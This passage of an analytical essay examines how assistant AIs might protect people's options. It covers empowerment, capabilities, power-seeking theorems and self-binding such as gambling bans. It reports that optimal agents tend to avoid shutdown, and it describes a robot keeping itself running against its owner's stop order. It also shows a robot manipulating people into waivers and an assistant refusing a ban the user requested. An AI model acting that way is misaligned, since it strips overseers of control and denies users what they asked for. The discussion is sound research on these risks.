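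The advantage over inference also depends on how well an assistant can estimate empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) repeated the grid test with up to ten blocks. In the harder versions, Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant acting at random, and inference also failed. A new way of estimating empowerment, based on how the person behaves, did much better. In a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91, compared with 69 for random actions, 39 for inferring the person's reward and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. These tests used simulated people.

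### Control over things nobody cares about

The grid is a favourable test for empowerment because the person's goal is a square and her empowerment depends largely on which squares she can reach. In the hospital, the measure could still favour giving a patient control over the colour of the ceiling lights when she needs to get to the bathroom.

The theory behind the newer method doesn't remove this objection. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long enough horizon, empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward a person can achieve. The proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Under that assumption, she is as likely to care about a particular shade of light as about being in the bathroom, so control over the lights would be valuable to her on average.

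A robot could try to learn which features to ignore. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), when a system learns representations through empowerment, they capture only the aspects of its environment that are relevant to control. These representations would include the lights, which the patient can control, but not the weather.

Calculating empowerment also requires a model of the world, and Salge and colleagues point out that the result is only an approximation that depends on the quality of that model. An assistant that maximises empowerment doesn't represent someone's goals, so it can't be wrong about them, but it can still make the other errors, such as overestimating what a patient can do.

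### Four remedies

Designers can widen the prior by including more people, goals and features. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Alice writes a reward that sends her robot to a pot of gold and favours dirt paths. She never thought of lava, so the reward leaves it out, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives into it. The paper suggests treating the reward as evidence of what she wants. A reward that also penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour in the places she had in mind, so the robot shouldn't assume that she doesn't mind lava. This doesn't help if the robot's model can't distinguish lava from dirt. Wide priors also take more computation, and Carey considers it intractable to reason about all possible worlds and values. Under the worst-case rule with a very wide prior, the goals of the most extreme person imaginable would determine every choice.

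Asking people can reveal things that a list leaves out, if the question allows an answer that isn't on the list. A robot that asks the nurse whether to park by the cupboard or the lift may never hear about the cleaner. It would learn more by asking who else uses the corridor. But an answer helps only if the robot can represent it, and a robot that interprets answers with a faulty model may misread them. This is a reason to give people at least one instruction, such as "stop", that the robot can follow without interpretation.

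With softer optimisation, as in Heitzig and Potham's design, the robot doesn't always choose the action with the highest score. Suppose the hospital robot uses the worst-case scores of 6 and 5, and chooses each place with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. It still blocks the cupboard 73% of the time, and over ten separate decisions it would almost certainly block the cleaner at least once. Random choice also gives up some value whenever the model is right. It would be better to act only when the lead is larger than the likely error. If the designer thinks the goal distribution could be off by 0.2, the cupboard spot's lead of 2 points is less than the possible error of 4, so the robot should ask someone or look for another place.

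Monitoring requires the least knowledge in advance. Maximising everyone's empowerment requires a model of what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues think may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. A robot can more easily notice that someone has been standing in front of a trolley for two minutes. The trapped person in Du and colleagues' grid similarly stopped next to a block that the assistant had just moved. Du and colleagues observe that the assistant could have freed her by switching at that point from inferring her goal to maximising her empowerment. A robot could therefore infer goals as long as people are making progress, and clear the way when someone gets stuck.

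Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, so it works better for trolleys, which can be moved back, than for medicines that the robot might throw away. It also misses people who stay away. If the cleaner finds the cupboard blocked three mornings in a row and starts using one on another floor, the robot sees only an empty corridor. To discover the problem, someone would have to ask her or check whether fewer people have used the corridor since the robot came.

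## Resources that are useful for almost any goal

A hospital robot whose model leaves out the cleaner could still avoid blocking her way by following a simple rule to keep corridors clear. Almost everyone in a hospital needs the corridors, whatever they are there to do. More generally, a designer could have a robot protect *convergent instrumental resources*, the things that help with nearly any goal, such as space, money, time and access. The robot would then need a list of these resources instead of a list of goals.

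### Primary goods and what people can do with them

In his 1971 theory of justice, the philosopher John Rawls compared people's positions by their shares of *primary goods*, which he presumed every rational person wants: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. A list like this appeals to designers because a robot can measure someone's money or floor space without knowing what she plans to do with it.

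Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) recounts his example of two people with equal resources, one of whom has a disability. If that person uses a wheelchair, she can go only where a wheelchair can go, and she has to spend part of her resources on it, which leaves less for everything else. Sen proposed comparing people's *capabilities*, what they are really able to do and be.

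A *conversion factor* is the degree to which a person can turn a resource into the ability to do something. How much mobility a woman gets from a bicycle depends on her physical condition, the roads, and whether her society lets women cycle. A robot that tears up a cycle path she uses therefore reduces her mobility, even if her bicycle is undamaged.

### Eight units of land

Suppose a gardener might want any one of ten things, from a herb bed that needs 1 unit of land to an orchard that needs 10. She has 8 units, so she can achieve eight of the ten goals. Her neighbour also has 8 units but uses a wheelchair and needs wide paths between the beds, so each goal takes twice as much land (2, 4, 6 units and so on), and she can achieve four. A robot now needs 3 units to store compost.

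| | Land | Gardener's goals within reach | Neighbour's goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| If the robot takes 3 units from her | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A robot that protects land treats the two losses as equal. A robot that counts lost goals takes the land from the neighbour, because she would lose two goals and the gardener would lose three. Her disability becomes a reason to take land from her. Sen criticised utilitarianism on similar grounds, because maximising total benefit gives less income to people who benefit less from extra income.

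The result reverses if the robot looks at proportions. The neighbour loses half of her goals and the gardener three eighths, so a logarithmic measure such as Heitzig and Potham's favours taking the land from the gardener. Moving from resources to capabilities therefore doesn't settle how to compare people. The same choice arises when someone divides all 16 units between them:

| Aim | Gardener's land | Neighbour's land | Gardener's goals | Neighbour's goals |
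|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal land | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Most goals in total | 10 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Equal goals (1 unit left over) | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Protecting land still has an advantage over protecting listed goals. If nothing else changes, a person who keeps all her land can still reach every goal she could reach before, including goals the designer never thought of, such as keeping bees. But the robot can do harm without taking any land. If it packs down the soil by driving over the gardener's beds, so that every goal needs twice as much space, she can reach four goals instead of eight. That is a bigger loss than the 3 units, and a measure of land alone doesn't detect it.

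Counting goals one at a time can also understate a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent who could hold a job or look after her children at home, but not both, and argues that what matters is which combinations are open to her. With 8 units, the gardener can choose among 12 pairs of goals that fit together on her land, but with 5 units she can choose among only four. The neighbour goes from two pairs to none.

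### Who writes the list of capabilities

A robot that protects capabilities needs to know which ones matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a list of ten that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends. They are staying alive, being healthy, having one's body respected, using one's mind and senses, feeling emotions, planning one's own life, relating to other people, relating to other species, playing, and having a say over one's surroundings. Nussbaum argues that governments should guarantee every citizen a minimum level of each, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another. She deliberately keeps the items general so that the policies based on them can be decided locally, and she regards the list as open to revision.

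Sen refuses to defend "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities" chosen by theorists without public discussion. He wants communities to decide for themselves which capabilities matter, partly to avoid paternalism. But he doesn't simply defer to what people say they want, because deprived people may lower their expectations. Similarly, if the neighbour has never planned more than two beds, a robot that learns from her habits may conclude that she can spare the rest of her land. Sen's standard is what people "have reason to value". Interpreters disagree about whether that means what someone has concluded is valuable, what she would value after proper reflection, or what is objectively valuable.

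Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, distinguishes political from epistemological reasons for and against making a list, and sides with Nussbaum's approach. Nussbaum's critics object that her approach leaves too little room for democratic deliberation. The encyclopedia cites a count of at least 14 methods for selecting capabilities, some of which combine philosophical principles with surveys or public discussion.

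Nussbaum's approach has a practical advantage for a robot that affects strangers, because people who are passing through or haven't arrived yet won't be at the meeting where the community draws up its list. Minimum levels also prevent the robot from treating the neighbour's disability as a reason to take her land. If everyone must be able to reach at least three goals, the robot may take up to 5 units from the gardener but only 2 from the neighbour, so the compost has to go on the gardener's land.

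However, the minimum doesn't protect the gardener above that level, so the robot could reduce her from eight goals to three without breaking the rule. A robot also can't tell from an item as general as "play" whether to protect a bench or a football pitch. A sensible compromise would be to fix a short list of minimums in advance, let the people who use a place fill in the details, and add some further penalty for losses above the minimums.

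### Why an AI system might want the same things

Whatever helps people with almost any goal is likely to help an AI system too. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that most goals would give a capable AI system a reason to acquire resources. Extra resources make more plans possible, and if the system can ignore any resources it doesn't need, its best plan never gets worse and often gets better, whether it is proving theorems or making paperclips. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture.

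Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a formal version. Turner told AXRP that he wrote the paper to find out why preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals also seemed to preserve its ability to pursue the right one. The paper measures an agent's power by averaging the best return it could get over a distribution of reward functions:

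$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the highest future return available from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, because the agent can't change where it is now. The fraction in front turns the rest into an average reward per step.

Suppose a cleaning robot can enter either a storeroom, whose door will lock behind it permanently, or a hall, from which it can settle in a kitchen or a workshop. Each room has a random reward per step between 0 and 1. The robot's power is 1/2 in the storeroom, the average of one random reward, and 2/3 in the hall, the average of the better of two.

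The same measure can describe people. Suppose each goal has an independent random value between 0 and 1, and a person picks the best one she can reach. Taking 3 units of land from the gardener would lower the gardener's power by 0.06 (from 8/9 to 5/6), while taking them from the neighbour would lower the neighbour's by 0.13 (from 4/5 to 2/3). By this measure, the robot should take the gardener's land. Counting goals gives the opposite answer because it ignores that a person who loses her best goal can still pursue her second choice.

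### What the theorem says

A state's power depends on the distribution of goals. If the robot cares only about being in the storeroom, the storeroom gives it the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and ask which action is best under most of these rearrangements. They don't claim that some states always offer more power.

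For example, there are six ways to assign values of 3, 2 and 1 points per step to the three rooms. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward goes left only if the storeroom is worth 3. This happens in two of the six cases, and in the other four it goes right.

The paper's main theorem covers agents of this patient kind, for which only the situations where they can end up matter. It has two conditions:

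- The endings available on the right must include a copy of those on the left. In other words, it must be possible to swap the labels of some states so that every left-hand ending becomes a right-hand one. Here, swapping "storeroom" and "kitchen" does this.
- The endings being compared must not share any states with the agent's other possible endings. This holds here because the robot has no others.

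Under these conditions, at least as many rearrangements favour the right as the left, whatever the original rewards were. The proof uses the same swap. If a set of rewards makes the storeroom best, swapping the rewards of the storeroom and the kitchen makes the kitchen best, so every rearrangement that favours the left has a matching one that favours the right. The workshop has no counterpart on the left, so sometimes more rearrangements favour the right.

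Another result in the paper also holds for impatient agents, but it requires a copy of every step of the path. The fork doesn't meet this requirement because the robot has to pass through the hall to reach the kitchen but enters the storeroom directly.

Being switched off is usually a single ending that leads nowhere else, like the storeroom, so the theorem implies that patient optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown if they can still reach several other endings. The paper illustrates this with the game Pac-Man, in which the player can reach thousands of endings by staying alive but only one by dying immediately. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them are very different from the game's own score.

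The original theorem guarantees its result for only half of the rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the share grows with the number of copies. In a small graph with one dead end and three other places to stop, at least three quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding the dead end. The paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

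### Optimal agents and arbitrary goals

The theorem describes optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, includes a chapter that extends the theory to learned policies.

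Turner has since become more critical of one way of applying such results. In a note on his website, attached to an article by Stavrianos, he warns against saying that reward "incentivizes" behaviour. He thinks a reward signal often works more like a learning rate for each piece of training data, shaping what a system learns without becoming the system's goal. If so, a result about which actions would maximise most reward functions doesn't directly predict what a trained system will do.

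The result also counts every rearrangement equally, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. If a designer rewards the robot for returning to the storeroom when it has finished, it goes left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking.

The vote can depend on how the designer describes the environment, as the penalties for the lamp and the door did. If the designer records four corners of the storeroom as separate states where the robot can stop, but the kitchen and the workshop as one state each, the left has four endings and the right has two. Two thirds of the rearrangements then favour the locked storeroom.

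Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim that power is useful for most goals has at least some truth, but may be of little help in predicting what an agent will do, because the agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer. For instance, a van and a workshop would give a robot different abilities, so neither clearly offers more power.

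Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of this claim in arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival. It quotes a well-known version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that because certain things are useful for a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. But a resource can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. A robot that stores compost on 3 units of land has little reason to fight for a tenth unit. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is not the best course for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so a few goals that gain a great deal can outweigh many that lose a little.

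None of these results shows that other people lose anything. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers others.

### Power among several agents

Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, extended the measure to games in which each player's reward depends on what everyone does. A player's power is the best she could do for each goal she might have, averaged over those goals, if the others keep their present strategies:

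$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big]$$

Here $t_i$ is player $i$'s goal, $a_i$ is her action, $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies, and $f_i$ is her expected reward given these.

The main result is that in *constant-sum* games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$, the players' total power is at least $c$. It equals $c$ only if everyone is already making the best response to everyone else. This is because each player's power is at least the reward she expects, since she could always keep her current strategy, and it is higher if she could do better by changing strategy. The expected rewards add up to $c$, so total power can't be less than $c$.

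Suppose the gardener leaves 10 litres of water in one of two sheds each night, and a robot may look in one of them. If it picks the right shed, it takes the water. Otherwise she keeps it.

| Strategies | Gardener's power | Robot's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose the left shed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The robot starts choosing at random | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Both choose at random | 5 | 5 | 10 |

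In the first row, the gardener gets no water, but she could keep all of it by switching sheds, so her power is 10. When the robot starts choosing at random, her power falls by half and the robot's doesn't change. A monitor that tracked only the robot's power would miss her loss.

Oddly, total power in the table is highest when the players leave each other the most mistakes to exploit, so the gardener has a power of 10 in the one row where she always loses her water. When both play as well as they can, the total is fixed. Stavrianos takes this to suggest that, more generally, one agent's gain in power tends to come at another's expense, though the theorem proves only the constant-sum case.

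The opposite extreme is a game in which everyone receives the same reward. A follow-up, *Game-Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility*, reports a partial result that power isn't scarce in such games. It hypothesizes that scarcity depends on how closely the players' goals agree.

### Experiments with a human and an AI

People and machines usually have goals that are neither identical nor opposed. Harris and Suo (2022) studied such cases in *Instrumental convergence*, using simulated agents in gridworlds, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They distinguished the agents' terminal goals, which each agent wants for their own sake, from their instrumental goals, which are the situations that give each agent power. Instrumental goals agree when the situations that give the AI more power also give the human more, and conflict when they give the human less.

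The agents' instrumental goals conflicted by default on a three-by-three grid when their terminal goals were independent. Harris and Suo then used a larger, more complex grid to examine what strengthens the effect. They conclude that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete unless someone actively works to align those goals.

The AI's goal was unrelated to the human's, and it wasn't trying to make the human fail. Two agents can still get in each other's way if both benefit from the same position, such as a central square close to every other square. This fits the hallway experiments of Yang and colleagues, in which an assistant that served one person blocked another who wanted the same star.

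The experiments don't show how often this would happen outside a grid. Small grids give agents few ways to make more of what they both need. Harris also accepts that the setup is a useful model of the limit case but not of the period before it, when people and AI systems may relate differently.

### When a gain is somebody's loss

Whether a robot's gain harms anyone depends on what the resource was doing for them and whether the robot took it or made it:

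| What the robot does | Effect on the person's resources | Goals within her reach |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 3 of the gardener's 8 units | Loses 3 units | From 8 to 5 |
| Takes 3 units when the gardener has 14 | Loses 3 units | Still 10 |
| Takes 3 units when the neighbour has 14 | Loses 3 units | From 7 to 5 |
| Clears 3 units of bare rock for itself | None | No change |
| Uses 1 of the neighbour's 8 units to build raised beds, so that she needs no more land than the gardener | Loses 1 unit | From 4 to 7 |
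| Buys land until the price rises from 10 coins a unit to 16, when the gardener has 80 coins and no land | None | From 8 to 5 |

The first three rows show the same transfer of land. *Zero sum is a misnomer*, an essay on game theory, makes the general point that theft moves resources without creating any, but the thief's gain in utility can be very different from the victim's loss. Stavrianos's theorem therefore applies only if the players' rewards have a fixed total, which a fixed amount of land doesn't guarantee.

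The gardener with 14 units has 4 more than any single goal requires, so she can lose 3 and still pursue any one of her goals. She could then no longer pursue some combinations, such as an orchard of 10 units next to a vegetable bed of 4. The neighbour has no surplus, because her largest goals need up to 20 units.

The price example is the hardest for a robot that protects resources. The gardener still has all her coins, but the robot's purchases have changed what they can buy. A rule against taking people's property wouldn't prevent this. The designer would also have to limit how much the robot buys of anything scarce, or make it predict how its purchases affect people who haven't bought yet. Clearing bare rock could cause the same problem if the gardener would have wanted that rock in a few years.

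Some kinds of control can't be divided or produced in larger quantities. If a robot gains the ability to keep running after its owner orders it to stop, the owner loses the ability to stop it, however much land and money they both have. Turner and colleagues expect patient optimal agents to prevent their own deactivation in most cases, if they physically can.

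## When people choose to limit their own options

A robot that protects land, access or a list of goals treats every loss of them as harm, but people sometimes ask for such a loss. For example, a gambler may ban herself from betting sites, a saver may lock her account until Christmas, and a patient with bipolar disorder may tell her doctors to treat her in her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time. Philosophers and economists call this *self-binding*.

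Suppose a gambler has ten ways to spend an evening, and four of them involve online betting. She asks an AI assistant to put her on an exclusion register for life. The assistant earns 1 point for any registration and loses 5 points times the average drop in reachability over the ten evenings. A lifetime ban lowers the reachability of the four betting evenings from 1 to 0, an average drop of 0.4, so the penalty is 2 and the assistant refuses. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, a three-month ban lowers their reachability to 0.73, and the penalty is 0.54. The assistant therefore signs her up for three months, after which she can return to betting, which she wanted to prevent.

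### Why a smaller menu can be better

The standard example of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster described self-binding as a decision to set up something in the outside world now that makes one more likely to carry out another decision later. A gambler can do this by giving a friend their bank card, but not by merely resolving not to bet.

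The economist Thomas Schelling described such cases as a contest between two selves who take turns in control. One of his examples was a cocaine clinic in Denver where patients could write a letter confessing their drug use, which the clinic mailed if they failed a drug test. A doctor, for instance, could address the letter to the board that licensed him. Schelling had also shown that giving up options can give someone an advantage over other people. A house buyer who makes a large, enforceable bet that she won't pay more than a certain price may get the house for that price.

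Kreps's account of flexibility excludes all this, because it assumes that an extra option never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, replaced that assumption with an axiom they call *set betweenness*:

$$A \succeq B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succeq A \cup B \succeq B$$

If menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. Someone who feels no temptation judges a menu by its best item, so she finds the combined menu as good as A, but someone tempted by an item in B may find it worse than A.

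Together with standard conditions on rational choice, the axiom holds exactly when a person values menus by

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here $u$ is how good an item is when it is the only option, and $v$ is how tempting it is. The person picks the item with the highest $u + v$. If this isn't the most tempting item, her cost of self-control is the difference in $v$ between the most tempting item and the one she picks.

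Suppose a gambler can watch a football match or bet on it. Watching has $u = 10$ and $v = 0$. Betting has $u = 0$, with $v = 6$ on a mild evening and $v = 12$ on a bad one.

| Menu | Value when $v$ is 6 | Value when $v$ is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| {watch} | 10 | 10 |
| {watch, bet} | 4 | 0 |
| {bet} | 0 | 0 |

When both options are available, she watches the match on a mild evening, but resisting the urge to bet takes 6 points of effort. On a bad evening, she bets. She is better off on either evening if betting isn't available, although counting options would rank having both higher.

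Only the most tempting item affects how much temptation lowers the value. If two betting sites each have a $v$ of 6, blocking one of them leaves the value at 4, so an assistant that compromises by blocking half of the sites would not help her. Blocking both raises the value to 10.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that set betweenness rules out some plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose the gambler craves football bets on half of her evenings and roulette on the other half, with a $v$ of 6 for whichever she craves. Adding only football to the match gives an average value of 7, and so does adding only roulette. With both on the menu, she has to resist a craving every evening, and the value is 4. The combined menu is worse than either smaller menu, which the axiom forbids.

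The model also shows why a machine can't tell from watching someone bet whether she enjoys it or is giving in to temptation. The two kinds of bettor choose different menus of options beforehand, so a request to be banned from betting is evidence of which kind she is.

### What happens when people bind themselves

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a test in the Philippines of a savings account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they provided documents, but nobody did so in the first six months.

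The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a rural bank and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, of whom 202 accepted. After a year, bank savings in the group assigned to receive the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, a gain equal to 81% of the earlier balance. This estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. The difference in average savings was not significant when compared with a third group, whom the bank had only encouraged to save. But people assigned to receive the offer were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group, and 6 points more likely than the encouraged group, to have increased their savings at all.

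Half of the locked accounts never received a second deposit. But of the 110 accounts that reached their unlock date, clients left the money in 109. This suggests that few regretted the lock, although inertia could also explain leaving 100 pesos in an account. Some clients may have been protecting the money from relatives rather than from themselves. If so, the lock preserved the saver's options by preventing others from using the money.

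Smoking is a harder test. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered 781 of 2,000 smokers a contract. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 83 signed. On average they put in about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

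The more informative test was a surprise one at 12 months, when no deposits were at stake. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, and people who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the many smokers the testers couldn't find. Two of the three researchers had roles at a company that sells commitment contracts.

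Yet 66% of those who signed the contract failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. The contract helped some people quit, but a larger number lost money. Those who failed had deposited less, an average of 277 pesos compared with 1,080 for those who passed.

Gambling registers bind far more people, but the evidence for them is weaker. Australia's register, BetStop, has excluded people who sign up from all licensed online and telephone betting since August 2023. By the end of June 2026, 65,430 people had signed up, according to *BetStop* statistics from ACMA, the country's communications regulator. *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) found that 38% of registrants had chosen a lifetime ban and only about 2% had cancelled early.

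ACMA's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025) surveyed current and former registrants. Of those who answered, 78% said their quality of life had improved. It also reported that 81% had stopped betting on sports and races online or by phone and 15% had cut down. But only 381 of the 12,876 people invited took part, and nearly all of them were still on the register. The survey also had no control group of gamblers who wanted a ban but didn't get one, which matters because people often sign up after a bad loss, and some of them would have cut down anyway.

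Many also get around their bans. Eccles describes people who register with betting companies under different details or use a relative's account. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024) cites a multi-venue scheme in which about a third of participants broke their exclusion. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) notes that people in Sweden typically do so through foreign websites. The temptation model would predict this when a ban leaves one tempting site open.

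### The earlier self and the later self

Someone who limits her own options may later ask for them back, and whoever enforces the limit then has to decide which request to follow. Gul and Pesendorfer compare their own model of such choices with an older one by Robert Strotz. In Strotz's model, a person's preferences change between morning and evening. Removing an evening option helps the morning self but may harm the evening self, so it isn't clearly an improvement. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person's preferences stay the same and temptation is a burden, so removing it makes her better off. Both models can describe a gambler who signs up for a betting ban in the morning and tries to bet at night, so her behaviour alone may not show which is right.

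Psychiatrists have debated the question for decades. In a *self-binding directive*, a person who is well describes the early signs of an episode and asks for treatment, including admission to hospital, even if she objects at the time. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. Supporters argue that mania can destroy the judgement needed for a meaningful refusal, and that overriding the refusal respects the decision she made when well. Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed comments from people with bipolar disorder in a British survey, published in 2021. About four in five of these respondents endorsed the idea, mostly because, they said, illness distorted their thinking.

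The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in the 1980s that such contracts let doctors confine people who would otherwise have a right to refuse. A patient may also have changed her mind for good reasons, such as a drug's bad side effects last time. Family or doctors may have pressed her to sign. The difficulty is greatest early in an episode, when treatment would do the most good but she can still explain her refusal clearly.

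One reply is to ask the patient after her manic episode ends. If she is grateful then, her judgements before and after the episode agree with each other and conflict with the one she made during it. But the doctors have to act before they know what she will say, and a patient who has just left a locked ward may have reasons to sound grateful even if she isn't. A patient with dementia may never be able to make such a later judgement.

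John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that people should generally be free to make choices that affect only themselves, but that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. The principle of freedom, Mill wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free." He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of it.

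The argument depends on how much a person gives up. A gambler who signs a lifetime ban loses one pastime and keeps control of the rest of her life. The patient gives up more, but only for a few weeks and to recover her ability to choose. Neither resembles slavery, where another person gains permanent control. An AI system that accepted someone's request to run their life from then on and ignore all later objections would be much closer to slavery.

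A measure that counts options over a longer period may already favour some self-binding. Suppose an untreated episode leaves the patient with ten options for a month and then, because of debts and a lost job, with four for the next 11 months. That makes 54 option-months. If a hospital stay leaves her with one option for a month and then all ten for the next 11, the total is 111. But the calculation has to account for her consent separately, because the total is the same whether or not she signed a directive, and a machine that maximised it would also commit a patient who had never agreed to anything.

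### Four repairs

A designer could add "being bound" to the list of goals the gambler might have. Suppose the list contains two goals, placing a bet and being on the register, and an unregistered gambler is one step away from each. With a discount factor of 0.9, each goal is worth 0.9 to her, so the average is 0.9. Once she registers, betting is worth 0 and being registered is worth 1, so with equal weights the average falls to 0.5. The assistant still does best to leave her unregistered, because she could register later. The result changes only if the designer gives being bound more than 90% of the weight, and a designer who does that has more or less decided what she wants.

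The fix also weakens protection in other cases. If being barred from betting counts as a possible goal, so does being locked in a room, and a robot that jams a student's door gets some credit for helping her reach that goal.

Another approach is to measure the loss against what the person would have done alone. If the gambler would have registered without help, betting is already unavailable in the baseline, so the assistant can fill in the form without penalty. The same filter stopped an agent from taking a person's sushi off the conveyor belt. But it works only for gamblers who would have registered anyway, and they need the assistant least. Eccles reports that only a third of Australians who had bet in the past year knew about the register, and ACMA found that only 38% of registrants had signed up right away after hearing of it. For a gambler who has never heard of the register, or who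 would have put off signing up for a year, the baseline is continued betting, so the whole ban counts as damage.

The baseline also includes her lapses. If, without help, she would have registered and then cancelled after four months, an assistant that helps her stay on the register is penalised from the fifth month on. An assistant that correctly predicts this lapse therefore has a reason not to help her stay registered.

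A third repair exempts losses that a person has knowingly requested. This fits the gambler, the saver and the patient, and it doesn't require a guess about their goals. But people can understand a contract and still mispredict their own behaviour. In Giné and colleagues' experiment, field staff checked with smokers who had received the offer. More than 90% could describe its main terms accurately, but two thirds of those who signed lost their money. *When Commitment Fails*, another study in the Philippines, let savers choose their own penalty for missing an instalment, to test whether people choose such contracts well.

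The exemption covers the request to be bound but includes no rule for a later request for release. Suppose the gambler asks the assistant at two in the morning to get her off the register. Removing her would restore her options, so there is no penalty, and the request is as well informed as the first. The assistant would therefore help with both. To hold her to her earlier choice, it needs a rule that sometimes puts the earlier request above the later one, which is what the psychiatric debate is about.

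Exempting requests from the penalty also gives a machine a reason to get people to make them. A kitchen robot that needs the last egg could avoid the penalty by persuading the student to sign a waiver for eggs. A violent partner could also make someone request a lock on her own bank account. The designer would have to check who suggested a request and who gains from it, and would still have to apply Mill's limit to requests that give up too much.

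The remaining fix is to require confirmation and a delay. BetStop makes signing up quick and imposes these requirements almost entirely when people try to leave. Someone who registers for the first time can't leave for three months. Anyone who wants to end a longer ban early has to talk to a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, sign a declaration and wait seven days. If they have named a support person, that person is told about the application.

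An assistant with a penalty on lost options would delay registering the gambler for a ban, when it should delay her leaving it. Registering removes options and leaving restores them, so a rule that requires confirmation before irreversible steps, like the one Heitzig and Potham derive, applies to registration. Suppose the gambler wants a ban the morning after a heavy loss, and has a one in five chance of changing her mind on each following day. After a seven-day wait, she would still want it only 21% of the time. The same wait helps her if it comes before she can leave the ban. If an urge to bet has an even chance of surviving each day, it lasts a week less than 1% of the time.

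A delay can show how long a wish lasts, but not whether the person should have it. It works for a craving that passes by morning, but a manic episode can last for weeks. A patient may confirm her refusal of treatment every day, and the damage is done before the wait ends. A delay can also trap someone whose circumstances have changed, which is why the Philippine savings account had exceptions for emergencies.

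The option to return to gambling can trouble people even if they don't use it. GAMSTOP, the British self-exclusion register for online gambling, found in an evaluation that 71% of its users chose five years, the longest ban available. Over 40% of respondents wanted longer bans because they found it stressful to know that theirs would end. Swedish users in *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (2025) wanted clearer obstacles to returning when an exclusion ran out. Some advocates told Eccles that leaving BetStop early was too easy, and he recommended considering stronger proof that people had taken advice. He also recommended closing a loophole that let anyone who had previously been on the register cancel at any time.

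An assistant could ask the gambler, when she signs up, how long the ban should last and how hard it should be to lift. She knows her own habits better than the designer does, and the assistant could use her answer to handle a later request to lift the ban, a case the third repair leaves open. This also lets her decide in advance how much say she will have later, so someone else, such as a legislator, would have to set the longest wait and the widest ban that a person may impose on herself.
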